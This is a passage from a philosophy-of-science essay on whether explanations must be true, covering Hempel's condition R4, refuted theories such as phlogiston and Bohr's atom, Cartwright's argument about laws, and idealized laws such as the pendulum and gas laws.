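In 1967 the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner used the same idea in an account of how one theory reduces to another. On his account, the new theory strictly implies a corrected version of the old one. The corrected version must be more accurate than the original and closely resemble it. The new theory should also show why the original worked as well as it did.

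Wilfrid Sellars went further and denied that theories explain observed generalizations by implying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* quotes him as saying that theories explain why objects obey the laws they do "to the extent that they do". On this view, the explanandum is the objects' behaviour. A gas nearly obeys the simple law relating its pressure, volume and temperature because it is a cloud of molecules that move in certain ways. If the gas departs from the law at high pressure, the theory has to explain that too.

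The corrected law alone doesn't explain why Kepler's third law worked so well. It would be just as true in a solar system where one planet had half the sun's mass, and there Kepler's law would fail badly. We also need to know that no planet has more than about 1/1,047 of the sun's mass. If we again ignore the pull of the planets on one another, it follows that for every planet

$$m_0 < \frac{a^3}{T^2} \leq m_0\left(1 + \frac{1}{1047}\right).$$

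The values for any two planets therefore differ by less than 0.1 per cent. This is an approximative explanation in Hempel's sense, and the corrected law is one of its steps. The two solutions are therefore parts of the same explanation. They differ only in which conclusion we call the explanandum, and neither requires explaining a falsehood.

Feyerabend had a more radical objection to both. He argued that when a new theory replaces an old one, the words they share change their meanings, so no deduction can connect the two theories. But he also says that the theories contradict each other, and it is hard to see how they can if the meanings differ, since one must deny what the other asserts. Newton and Galileo do seem to disagree about the same thing, namely how the falling body's speed changes on the way down.

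### Rival theories of the same facts

Feyerabend also argued that if explanation is deduction, as Hempel's model says, then all the successful theories in a field must be consistent with one another. He thought it unreasonable to demand this of new theories, because observations always have some margin of error and several incompatible theories can fit them. Sometimes scientists discover what is wrong with one theory only by comparing it with another.

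Hempel agreed that the demand was unsound but denied that his model led to it. The model concerns the relation between one explanans and one explanandum, and does not require different explanations to be consistent with each other. In his example, three objects have both a property P and a property Q. Given that they have P, we can deduce that they have Q from either of two contradictory hypotheses: that all P's and nothing else are Q's, or that all P's and some other things are Q's.

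This answers Feyerabend when the explanandum is a set of facts that both theories imply, but not when it is the older theory itself, because a consistent theory can't imply something that contradicts it. Hempel can avoid the demand in that case only because he doesn't require Newton's theory to imply that Galileo's law is exactly true.

Rivadulla (2017), in *Scientific explanation and the troubles with Causal explanations in physics*, draws a different lesson from such cases. Physicists can derive Kepler's third law from two incompatible theories of gravitation, Newton's and Einstein's. He concludes that the derivation can't be a *causal* explanation of how the planets move. But the conflict alone doesn't imply this. Two detectives may give incompatible accounts of what killed Jones, and one of them may still have found the cause. If explanations must be true, the conflict implies only that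 at most one of the accounts is an explanation.

Rivadulla also remarks that if Kepler's laws are very nearly true, it must be possible to explain why they describe the planets so well. The explanandum need not change whenever physicists change their theory. Newton's corrected law is also only very nearly true if Einstein is right. But the values of $a^3/T^2$ for the planets agree to within 1 per cent. That was true before Newton, follows from both theories, and remains true whichever theory explains it.

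## Do refuted theories still explain?

The planets follow Kepler's laws closely, so Newton had something true to explain. But if general relativity is right, his theory is false. Under Hempel's factuality condition (R4), it has therefore never explained the planets or the tides, although physics teachers still use it to explain both.

### Three refuted theories

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists commonly believed that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and gives it off while burning. In their view, air can hold only so much phlogiston, so a candle in a sealed jar will go out, sooner in a smaller jar, and a second candle won't burn in the same air. They also thought that a metal was a powder, called a calx, combined with phlogiston. Heating the metal in air would drive off the phlogiston and leave the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought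 was rich in phlogiston, would give the metal back.

All of this does happen, but there is no phlogiston. A burning candle takes oxygen out of the air, and a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, so 100 grams of tin turn into about 127 grams of calx. If the tin had lost phlogiston instead, it should have become lighter. Still, the phlogiston theory was a serious one. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, discusses Philip Kitcher's view that it at first fitted the observations about as well as Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory did, and that it failed on evidence from the 1780s.

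Newton explained the tides by the moon's gravity. The moon pulls the near side of the earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side. The oceans therefore bulge on both sides, and most coasts pass through both bulges as the earth turns, which gives them two high tides a day. If $M$ is the moon's mass, $d$ its distance and $r$ the earth's radius, the difference between its pull on the near side and at the centre is, per kilogram,

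$$\frac{GM}{(d-r)^2} - \frac{GM}{d^2} \approx \frac{2GMr}{d^3}.$$

The same formula gives the sun about 46 per cent of the moon's effect on the tides. Tides should therefore be largest when the sun and moon are in line, at new and full moon, and smallest at half moon, and they are. On the usual reading of general relativity, however, there is no force of gravity. Masses curve space and time, and the planets follow the straightest possible paths. General relativity and Newton's theory also disagree about Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Their predictions for the tides differ by far too little to matter.

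Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, from 1913, concerns the light that hydrogen gives off when heated, which has only certain wavelengths. Johann Balmer had already found a formula for some of them by playing with the numbers. Bohr derived the formula by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, where its angular momentum is a whole multiple of $h/2\pi$ ($h$ is Planck's constant). Its energy in the $n$th orbit is then

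$$E_n = -\frac{E_0}{n^2}, \qquad E_0 \approx 13.6 \text{ electronvolts},$$

and Bohr could calculate $E_0$ from $h$ and the electron's mass and charge. An electron that drops from the third orbit to the second gives off the energy it loses as light:

$$13.6 \times \left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{9}\right) \approx 1.89 \text{ electronvolts}.$$

Dividing 1,240 by this energy gives a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, and hydrogen does have a bright red line there. Modern quantum mechanics keeps Bohr's energies but not his orbits. The electron has no definite path, and in its lowest state its orbital angular momentum is zero, not $h/2\pi$ as in Bohr's theory.

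### "The theory explains" and "we have an explanation"

Hempel could say that the phlogiston theory "afforded an explanation" without giving up R4, because he was illustrating what the notion of a *potential* explanation is useful for. His other example was asking whether a new and untested law would explain something.

Others think such remarks count against R4. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen attacks a short argument for scientific realism, the view that science aims at true theories. According to the argument, science aims to find explanations, and an explanation must be true, so science aims to find true theories. Van Fraassen replies that this relies on an ambiguity. "This theory explains the tides" states a relation between a theory and a fact, and people can say it without believing the theory. "We have an explanation of the tides" also conveys that the theory is acceptable.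 This doesn't imply that the theory is true either, because on his view accepting a theory requires only the belief that it is "empirically adequate", meaning that what it says about observable things is correct.

Van Fraassen argues that a theory need not be true to explain, and his evidence is how scientists and philosophers talk. Around 1900, an astronomer could say that Newton's theory explained many planetary motions and also admit that it seemed inconsistent with Mercury's. Darwin wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts as well as natural selection does, an odd remark if false theories by definition explain nothing. Gilbert Harman held that a theory's power to explain is part of our evidence for it, so we must be able to recognize that power before we believe the theory. Van Fraassen also says that Newton *had* an explanation of the tides. This can't mean that Newton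 had a true theory, since a theory that was true then would still be true now. It must mean that he had an acceptable theory which explains the tides.

Hempel can agree with much of this. Darwin and Harman were both judging what a theory would explain if it were true, and that requires only a potential explanation. "We have an explanation" corresponds roughly to Hempel's well-confirmed explanation, although van Fraassen asks for evidence only about observable things and doesn't think that explaining requires deduction. The main difference is that van Fraassen sees no need for Hempel's third category, true explanation.

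The remark about Newton and the tides is harder to translate, because it sounds like praise for something Newton achieved. But all of van Fraassen's examples use the verb "explain" or the noun "explanation", and "because" is used differently. Nobody who knows about oxygen would say that the candle went out because the air was full of phlogiston. If R4 is a condition on what can correctly follow "because", his examples are not counterexamples to it.

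His own proposal also has a problem. To tidy up the language, he suggests that "theory T explains F" should mean that there are facts that explain F relative to T. For the tides, he cites the moon's gravitational pull. But if gravity is not a force, there is no such pull and so no such fact. The same goes for the release of phlogiston and the electron's drop between orbits. He could instead cite real facts, such as the moon's position or the sealing of the jar, but phlogiston was supposed to explain why sealing the jar puts out the candle.

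### What the word "explanation" names

Van Fraassen observes that someone who says "There is the explanation!" may be pointing to a fact, a theory or a thing. Much of the disagreement about whether refuted theories still explain depends on which of these we mean by "explanation".

Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, defends what he calls the ontic conception of explanation, on which to explain an event is to fit it into the causal and lawful patterns in the world. Craver makes the stronger claim that an explanation, in the basic sense, is the cause or mechanism itself, and that texts and models are explanations only in so far as they represent it. On this view, the falling oxygen level was the explanation of why candles go out in jars before anybody had heard of oxygen. The phlogiston theory describes no part of what puts them out, so it does not explain why they go out.

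Salmon found both ideas in Hempel. Near the start of his 1965 essay, Hempel says an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. At the end, he says it shows how the event fits into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon suspected Hempel had not noticed the difference. The difference matters for refuted theories. An eighteenth-century chemist who believed in phlogiston had good reason to expect the candle to go out, but he had not fitted the event into any real laws.

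If explanations are facts, it makes little sense to ask whether they must be true, because facts can't be false. R4 then becomes a condition on *descriptions* of explanations, so a wrong description doesn't give the explanation. If explanations are theories or arguments, the phlogiston explanation exists in old textbooks and is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that philosophers who don't separate a realist sense of "explanation" from an epistemic one get into purely semantic disagreements. This seems to be partly such a case. Salmon and van Fraassen would both talk about oxygen if asked why the candle went out. They would disagree about whether to say that an eighteenth-century chemist had explained it, but both could give him credit for his reasoning.

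The remaining disagreement is about the aims of science, and surveys of how people use the word "explain" can't settle it. If a theory explains only by describing real patterns, a scientist who wants to explain the hydrogen spectrum has to find out what electrons really do. Van Fraassen thinks an acceptable theory is enough. He holds that anything else an explanation needs depends on the interests of the people who use the theory, and that meeting those needs gives them no extra reason to believe the theory.

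### Experiments on false explanations

However, surveys can test the claims that both sides make about usage. For *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues recruited 297 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 259 after removing those who had already taken part. Each person read three short stories about scientific accounts of the origin of life, colour experience or gamma-ray bursts. In one version, a Dr Nikro posts calculations showing how brain cells produce experiences of colour, and comes to understand how this actually happens. In others, he comes to understand only a way it could happen, or a way it could happen that is eventually shown to be false. People rated how far they agreed that the account "constitutes an explanation", from −3 to +3. The average ratings, split by how many college science courses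 people had taken, were as follows.

| Version | Fewer than five courses | Five or more courses |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Possibly accurate | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Possible, but later shown false | −0.14 | 0.09 |

People with little scientific training rated the false accounts clearly lower. Among those with more training, the drop was not statistically significant, which Braverman and colleagues take as tentative evidence that working scientists don't require accuracy.

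The evidence is very weak. The trained group rated only 26 accurate accounts and 22 false ones. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.4 to 1.8 points for the drop in its ratings, which includes the other group's drop of 1.4 points. The trained people may therefore have cared about falsehood as much as the other group did. They also were not working scientists, as Braverman and colleagues acknowledge.

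The average ratings for false accounts were near zero, but individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. This suggests that some people said yes and others said no, rather than that people felt neutral. We should expect this split if "explanation" can mean either an account of a certain kind or the actual reason.

Most other experiments on the word "explanation" have tested whether its use depends on understanding rather than truth. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, describe a 2014 study by Jonathan Waskan and colleagues about a scientist who models gamma-ray bursts. People agreed more strongly that the model was an explanation if it had made someone understand the bursts than if it could but had not, or if it was too complex for anyone to understand. A later experiment in the same study found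 a similar pattern among laypeople and scientists.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo approached the matter indirectly. People are readier to say that a company chairman brought about a side effect intentionally if it violates a norm than if it conforms to one. This is called the side-effect effect, and Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo treat it as a sign that people are making judgments about someone's state of mind. They ran three online experiments:

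- In the first, 209 people read about a vice-president who warns the chairman of a side effect, such as pollution. They were readier to say that the chairman *understood* why it would happen if it violated a norm.
- In the second, 292 people judged whether the vice-president had offered an *explanation*. The average rating, out of 7, was 5.80 if the side effect violated a norm and 5.46 if it didn't, though he described the mechanism in the same way.
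- In the third, the story told 382 people whether each man understood the mechanism. The norm now made no significant difference overall. The average rating was 5.26 if the vice-president understood what he was talking about and 3.50 if he didn't.

These results are awkward for Hempel, who wanted a notion of explanation that did not depend on anyone's state of mind. But they have little bearing on R4, since nothing in the stories suggests that the vice-president's account was ever false. They may also concern a different thing, because the question of whether someone "offered an explanation" is about an act of explaining, which is neither a fact about pollution nor an argument.

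Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo acknowledge that their data do not show how explanations *ought* to be classified. They add that anyone who claims to clarify a concept must eventually take account of how people use it. That is a fair standard for Hempel and van Fraassen, who both appealed to what people say. A better test of R4 would use the word "because". If people who had read that Dr Nikro's account was false still agreed that colour experiences arise because of the process he described, that would be strong evidence against R4 as a claim about usage, but it is hard to imagine many of them agreeing.

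### If today's theories go the same way

A different argument against R4 relies on the history of science instead of usage. Newman, in *Beyond Structural Realism*, states the "pessimistic induction", which says that past theories have turned out to be false and that we have no reason to expect better of present ones. If we add that only true theories explain, it follows that science today probably contains few explanations, at least of the kind that depend on deep theories. (The claim that a dropped cigarette set fire to the haystack is safe enough.)

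Hempel could accept the conclusion, since he never claimed that we have many true explanations, and we would still have plenty of well-confirmed ones. But a well-confirmed explanation is one we have good reason to think true. If the history of science gives us good reason to think that our theories are false, it undermines these explanations too.

Woodward, in *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, finds the conclusion unacceptable. He says that, as far as anyone can tell, virtually every known theory is like Newton's in being a good approximation within some range but not exactly true. If that prevented a theory from explaining, science would contain almost no explanations, and the notion of explanation would not help us understand what scientists do.

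His solution is to require only some parts of an explanation to be right. On his account, an explanation shows how some things would have been different if others had been different. It therefore has to be at least approximately right about how some quantities depend on others and about the values we put in. By "approximately right" he means close enough within a stated range, not a score on some general measure of truthlikeness. The explanation doesn't have to be right about what the underlying things are.

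Newton's theory, for example, explains the tides even if there is no force of gravity. By his formula, a moon twice as far away would raise tides an eighth as strong. The theory explains the tides because general relativity gives almost exactly the same answer, and the masses and distances we put in are correct. General relativity explains more, because it also gives correct answers about strong gravity. Woodward gives other cases. Physicists who believed that light was a disturbance in a mechanical ether still knew a good deal about what reflection and interference depend on. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as something like a plum pudding, but he could steer electrons with magnets and establish that they have a negative charge.

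Bohr's theory comes out only half explained, so to speak. It gets the energies right, and the wavelengths do depend on the energies in the way he said. It therefore explains why hydrogen has a red line at 656 nanometres, *given* its energy levels. But Bohr derived the levels from the electron's angular momentum, and for the lowest state he put in the wrong value. By Woodward's standard, he did not explain why hydrogen has those levels. (Some philosophers, Alisa Bokulich among them, still find explanatory work for classical orbits.)

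Phlogiston is a harder case. *Making the unreal real* argues that it passes the tests some realists use to decide whether an entity exists, including whether scientists can manipulate it. Chemists who thought they were filling a jar with phlogiston were using up the oxygen in the jar, but they were right about how the candle's burning depended on what they did. Woodward says we can manipulate things successfully even if we misunderstand them. This leaves open whether the phlogiston theory explained why candles go out.

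If Woodward denies that the phlogiston theory explains how long a candle burns in a jar, because one of the theory's inputs is the amount of phlogiston in the air and phlogiston never existed, we can ask why he treats the force of gravity differently. If he accepts that it does, he has to count as explanatory a theory that most people would choose as an example of one that doesn't explain. Woodward reports that Stathis Psillos has denied that there is any principled way to separate claims about what exists from claims about structure. Woodward answers that people clearly can know how light behaves without knowing what it is. He is right, but the separation works in Newton's case because we can leave out the force and connect the masses and distances directly with the tides. We can also leave out phlogiston and connect the size of the jar directly with how long the candle burns. The remaining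 claim is correct, but it is a small part of what the chemists claimed and omits their account of why the size of the jar matters.

So Woodward opposes R4 less than he may seem to. He still requires truth, but he accepts approximate truth and requires it of fewer claims. A strict defender of R4 could get nearly the same result by leaving the false claims out of the explanans.

### Effectiveness instead of truth

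Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers go further and drop the requirement of truth, though their subject is understanding rather than explanation. De Regt (2015) had already argued that understanding a phenomenon is a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how it behaves. On his view, the theory has to be intelligible to the scientists who use it, but it doesn't have to be true. This leaves the question of which false theories can provide understanding. The phlogiston theory seems to have given chemists some understanding of burning, but the theory that angels push the planets doesn't help anyone understand them.

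De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, answer that the phlogiston theory was *effective* and the theory about angels is not. A theory is effective if it tends to produce scientific success, such as correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research. Newton's theory and the old fluid theories of heat and electricity pass this test, but astrology does not. An advantage of the test is that scientists can check whether a theory's predictions are correct more easily than whether the theory is true.

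But a theory can be effective without explaining. A sailor who believes that falling barometers cause storms will predict storms well, reef his sails in time and perhaps get interested in air pressure, but he still won't know why storms occur. De Regt and Gijsbers might say that he understands storms a little, in the sense that he can cope with them. If so, their condition can't replace R4, because coping with storms is different from knowing why they occur.

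It is also hard to exclude the angels without excluding phlogiston. Suppose someone believes that angels push each planet with exactly the force that Newton's law gives. Her predictions will be as good as Newton's. The natural reply is that the angels contribute nothing to her success. But the same reasoning may count against phlogiston, since a chemist could have predicted everything about the candle from the size of the jar and the number of candles already burned in it. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, defends the view that understanding requires truth, and holds that people can get true beliefs from a false theory. On that view, the chemists understood burning only to the extent that they had learned facts like a candle's need for fresh air.

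## Inexact laws and explanations that are nearly true

A law can fail R4 even if nobody has any intention of giving it up. An example is the law of the pendulum, which Hempel used in 1965 to explain why a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes two seconds to complete a full swing:

$$t = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}},$$

where $t$ is the period, $l$ the length and $g$ the acceleration of free fall. The formula gives 2.006 seconds. The rounding does no harm, since we can take the explanandum to be that the pendulum takes about two seconds. The trouble is with the law, which is exact only for vanishingly small swings. Gravity pulls the bob back with a force proportional to the sine of its angle from the vertical, and the formula treats this force as proportional to the angle itself. The error grows with the swing.

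| Greatest angle from the vertical | Period | Excess over the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.007 s | 0.05% |
| 20° | 2.021 s | 0.8% |
| 60° | 2.153 s | 7% |

The pendulum law is exact only for a swing of zero angle, and every swinging pendulum moves through a larger one, so the law is false as a universal statement about real pendulums. By R4, Hempel's own example is therefore not an explanation. Restricting the law to "simple" pendulums doesn't help, because a simple pendulum has all its mass at one point on a weightless thread, and no real pendulum does. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, points out that Galileo knew his pendulums did not exactly follow his own law. Physicists have used the law to explain the behaviour of real pendulums ever since.

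The length is not exactly 100 centimetres either, but this problem is easier to deal with. In *Imprecision and Explanation*, Mellor (1967) argues that measured quantities are imprecise but can still figure in testable deductive explanations. If we state the length as between 99.9 and 100.1 centimetres, the formula gives a period between 2.005 and 2.007 seconds. The premise about the length is then true, and only the law is false.

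The problem extends beyond Hempel's example. Michael Scriven argued in 1961 that inaccuracy is the key property of physical laws, and that nearly all of them are known to be in error. Scientists keep them because they are simple and accurate enough to be useful.

One remedy is to build the error into the law: "If a pendulum swings no further than 20 degrees, its period exceeds $2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$ by less than 1 per cent." This is true of an ordinary pendulum with a small, heavy bob, and it implies that Hempel's pendulum takes between 2.00 and 2.03 seconds. Hempel's approximative explanations put the margin of error in the conclusion, whereas this one also puts it in a premise. The remedy works only if the error is small and we know how small it is.

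### Cartwright's argument

Nancy Cartwright, in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, argued that the laws which do most of the explaining in science are often nowhere near true. That essay and its companion, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, both appeared in her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most events have several causes, and scientists explain them with laws that each deal with one kind of cause.
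2. If such a law is a statement about what happens in every case, it is false, because other causes change the outcome.
3. The law becomes true if we add the condition that no other cause is at work.
4. With that condition, it no longer applies to events with several causes, so it can't explain them.
5. The laws that explain such events are therefore false, and the corresponding true laws don't explain them.

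Her main example is a pair of bodies with both mass and electric charge. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is $Gmm'/r^2$, where $m$ and $m'$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Coulomb's law gives a similar formula for the force between two charges. Suppose that gravity alone would pull the bodies together with a force of 5 newtons, and that their charges alone would push them apart with a force of 3 newtons. The actual force is a pull of 2 newtons, which neither law gives.

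We can't repair this with a margin of error, the way we did with the pendulum. In a hydrogen atom, the electric force between the electron and the proton is about $2 \times 10^{39}$ times as strong as gravity. If the law of gravitation is supposed to give the total force, it isn't even approximately true there. Cartwright grants that the law is true if we add the condition "if there are no forces other than gravitational forces at work". With that condition, though, the law doesn't help explain why the two charged bodies attract each other with a force of 2 newtons.

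Snell's law is a less dramatic case. It relates the angle at which light enters a material to the angle at which it continues. Cartwright found it stated without qualification in an optics textbook, which some 500 pages later restricts it to materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. In other materials there are generally two refracted rays. She says that most materials are of this kind, so adding "for the most part" wouldn't make the law true.

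There is an obvious objection to step 5. For two bodies whose charges repel each other, physicists can write a single law that covers the mixed case:

$$F = \frac{Gmm' - kqq'}{r^2},$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the charges and $k$ is another constant. It gives the right answer, 2 newtons. Cartwright calls laws of this kind "super laws" and makes three points about them. They are often not available. When they are, they may explain very little. If someone asks why the quail in the garden bobs its head as it walks, it is not much help to hear that all quails do. And even a good super law leaves out how the separate causes combined to produce the result.

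The first point is important, but the other two are weak objections to this particular law. The law contains a separate term for each cause and shows how they combine, so it is nothing like the remark about quails.

Cartwright's other well-known example is from her garden, where she planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm, and many of them died. Camellias grow well in rich soil but can't tolerate heat at their roots, so she concluded that the hot soil had killed them. No law that she knew of implied that they would die, since some camellias thrive in such soil. Hempel would call her explanation incomplete and say it relies on a law nobody has yet stated. She replies that an incomplete explanation is at best an assurance that an explanation exists, and that God "may have written just a few laws and grown tired," so there may be no such law.

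This is a good argument against requiring laws, but it doesn't affect the requirement of truth. The soil was hot, and the heat killed the plants. If the soil had been cool, her explanation would have been wrong, however much she knew about camellias. The case of gravity and electricity does threaten R4, because the explanation there cites a law that seems to be false.

### Component forces and powers

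Most replies to Cartwright reject step 2. On this view, the law of gravitation gives only the force *due to gravity*, not the total force, and the force due to gravity is 5 newtons whether or not the bodies also have charges. Lewis Creary defended a version of this reply by distinguishing laws of causal influence, such as the law of gravitation, from laws of causal action, which state what the influences do when they act together. In mechanics, the law of causal action is that forces add up, with their directions taken into account.

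Cartwright answers that forces are added only in our calculations. On her view, the total is the only real force, and the 5-newton and 3-newton forces don't exist outside the calculation. If two people pull a body equally hard in opposite directions, it doesn't move a few feet to the left and also a few feet to the right.

That is true of motions, but it is less convincing for forces. Forster (1988) discusses a cup standing on a table, where gravity pulls the cup down and the table pushes it up equally hard. The total force on the cup is zero, as it would be if the cup were drifting through empty space, but the cup on the table is slightly compressed. Massin, in *The Composition of Forces*, holds that forces which don't accelerate a body put it under stress instead. If so, the two forces on the cup have an effect that a total force of zero can't explain.

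Philosophers still disagree about whether the separate forces exist. Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, sides with Cartwright, but for a different reason. If both the total force and the separate forces were real, each would be enough to cause the body's acceleration, so one of them would be redundant. Massin avoids this problem by identifying the total force with whatever part of the separate forces is not cancelled. In the example, the charges cancel 3 of gravity's 5 newtons, and the total force is the remaining 2 newtons of gravitational pull. *Forces in a true and physical sense* (2019) instead ties real forces to physical interactions, such as pushes and pulls, rather than to the resulting accelerations.

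R4 may not depend on who is right. Wilson rejects the separate forces but thinks that the laws can still state facts, and Spurrett also argues that Newton's and Coulomb's laws can remain true when both are at work. For example, if one of the bodies had twice the mass, with the charges and the distance unchanged, the total force would rise from $5 - 3 = 2$ newtons to $10 - 3 = 7$. The increase is exactly the 5 newtons that the law of gravitation gives for the added mass. The law is therefore right about what mass contributes to the total, and this is a fact about the mixed case.

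Cartwright doubts that this approach works outside mechanics. In a liquid mixture, differences in concentration and differences in temperature both make substances flow. Physicists have a law for each effect, but Cartwright says they have no general rule for combining such effects, only corrections that they work out case by case. This limits what scientists can deduce, but it shows that they often lack a premise, not that the premises they have are false.

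Cartwright's hardest case is the carbon atom, whose ground state has five energy levels. Physicists calculate them in stages. If they include the electric forces but ignore the electrons' spin, they get three levels. The interaction between each electron's spin and its motion then splits the lowest of these into three, which makes five in all. The level that splits is not one of the five, and it is not part of any of them in the way that a force of 5 newtons might be part of a total force. The atom *would* have three levels if only the electric forces were at work, but Cartwright asks how a truth about what would happen in quite different circumstances can help explain what actually happens.

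Part of the answer is that physicists add the two interactions, not the levels. Both interactions are terms in the equation for the whole atom, which gives the five levels. So there is a true explanans, and the three levels are a step in solving the equation. Cartwright could still say that someone who skipped this step would understand less about why there are five.

She also considers another reply, which keeps the law true by taking it to describe causal *powers*. On this view, two bodies have the power to attract each other with a force of 5 newtons even when their charges stop them from exercising it in full. But a power to produce 5 newtons doesn't imply a force of 2 newtons, so the explanation again needs a premise about how the powers combine. In 1983 she thought nobody had a good account of such powers, though she later defended a similar idea, which she called "capacities".

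### Unstated provisos

Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988) raises a problem close to Cartwright's in a different way. In his example, iron filings cling to a metal bar, so we conclude that the bar is a magnet. We predict that if we break it in two and hang the pieces side by side on long threads, they will form a straight line. But another strong magnet nearby could turn them parallel to each other, a draught could disturb them, and if we broke the bar at a high temperature, the pieces might no longer be magnets. The theory of magnetism doesn't rule any of this out, and it doesn't give a probability for draughts. Hempel used "proviso" for the unstated assumption that we have taken into account every relevant factor present.

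On his view, a proviso belongs to a particular use of a theory, not to the theory itself. When an astronomer calculates the motions of the planets from gravity alone, the proviso is that no other forces act on them. This helps R4, because the law of gravitation needs no exceptions if the proviso is a separate premise about the solar system. But that premise must then be true as well, and strictly it isn't, because sunlight pushes very slightly on the planets. The explanation therefore still has a premise that is only nearly true, but it is now one of the particular conditions instead of the law.

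Putting the proviso inside the law is worse, and Earman and Roberts (2013) discuss the resulting dilemma. Without a proviso, many laws are false. But if we add "unless something interferes" and can't list what counts as interference, the law risks becoming empty, since it would be true whatever happened.

Lange (1993) responds by giving up the idea that a law has to describe a regularity. Metal bars lengthen in proportion to the rise in their temperature, but not if someone is hammering on one end. Lange holds that stating this law means saying that, in certain contexts, a claim about the bar's temperature can properly be used to justify a claim about its length. Lange (2013) argues that the laws of an inexact science can count as laws if, taken together, they remain reliable enough for that science's purposes under a wide range of suppositions.

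If Lange is right, R4 needs rewording, because it was supposed to apply to premises that describe the world. In 1965, Hempel criticized a similar idea, Moritz Schlick's earlier view that a law of nature is a direction for forming statements rather than a statement itself. Nickel (2005) sees no need to give up truth here, arguing in *Truth in explanation* that it should have a central role in accounts of both laws with provisos and idealizations.

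### Close to the truth

None of these replies deals with the pendulum, whose law is inexact even if gravity is the only force that moves the bob. In *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, Niiniluoto (2018) therefore proposes changing R4 to require that an explanans be *truthlike* rather than true. He also relaxes R1, so that the explanans need only imply something sufficiently close to the explanandum.

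Truthlikeness differs from probability, because a statement we know to be false has a probability of zero but may still be close to the truth. For Niiniluoto, the target is the whole truth that a given language can express about some part of the world. A theory allows some possible states of the world and excludes others, and it is more truthlike the closer the states it allows are to the actual one. Suppose that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "It is cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, so it is closer to the truth than "It is cold, dry and still", which contains three.

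A true statement can score low on this measure. "Either it is hot or it isn't" is true but not truthlike, because it rules out no possibilities. Niiniluoto notes that his condition is stricter than Hempel's in this respect.

Niiniluoto can now say that Hempel's pendulum law explains why the pendulum takes about two seconds, because both the law and its result are close to the truth. He treats thresholds such as "close enough" as no worse than the ones in "well confirmed" or "probable", which scientists use all the time. He applies his condition to the whole theory, so that its better parts can make up for its mistakes, whereas Woodward wants only the theory's claims about what depends on what to be nearly right.

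### Removing idealizations one at a time

Niiniluoto combines this proposal with a method that Leszek Nowak and other philosophers in Poznań, in Poland, developed in the 1970s. They thought that Hempel had overlooked how many scientific laws contain hidden idealizations, and that the first step should be to state them. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is

$$pV = RT,$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. The law ignores the attraction between molecules, measured by $a$, and the space that the molecules take up, measured by $b$. It is false of real gases. The corresponding idealized law is a conditional:

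$$\text{If } a = 0 \text{ and } b = 0, \text{ then } pV = RT.$$

The next step, which Nowak called *concretization*, is to remove the assumptions one by one and correct the formula each time. Without the first assumption, we get

$$\text{If } b = 0, \text{ then } pV = RT - \frac{a}{V},$$

and without either of them, we get the law of Johannes van der Waals:

$$\left(p + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT.$$

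Nowak read the conditionals as elementary logic does, which makes them true of real gases just because their "if" parts are false. But then "If $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, then $pV = 7RT$" is also true of every real gas. Niiniluoto reads them as claims about how a gas *would* behave if its molecules had no size and did not attract one another. On this reading, the first conditional is true and the one with the 7 is false. If van der Waals's law holds for all values of $a$ and $b$, both of the earlier conditionals follow from it.

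This reading would let Hempel keep R4 unchanged, since the idealized law is now true. The pendulum law becomes true in the same way if it begins with "If the swing were vanishingly small". But Cartwright's question about the carbon atom applies here too. The truth about a pendulum with a vanishingly small swing doesn't yet explain anything about one that swings through 20 degrees. We can close the gap either by removing idealizations until the law applies to the real case, or by adding a premise that limits the error they cause. Niiniluoto gives the form of such a premise for gases: if $a$ and $b$ are small enough, then $pV$ is approximately equal to $RT$. The claim that the error is below 1 per cent for swings of up to 20 degrees does the same for pendulums. In both cases all the premises can be true, so we don't need truthlikeness.

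Removing an idealization doesn't always improve the prediction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, in a container of half a litre, the formulas give these pressures:

| What the formula takes into account | Pressure |
|---|---|
| Neither attraction nor size | 49.9 bar |
| Attraction only | 35.3 bar |
| Size only | 54.5 bar |
| Both | 40.0 bar |

The real pressure is close to the last figure. If a chemist first corrects for the size of the molecules, the formula contains one fewer false assumption, but its prediction is further from the truth. The two idealizations cause errors in opposite directions, so when one is removed, the other's error is no longer offset. Niiniluoto acknowledges that a mistaken concretization can lead away from the truth, but this correction is right, though the formula also requires another.

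### When closeness is not enough

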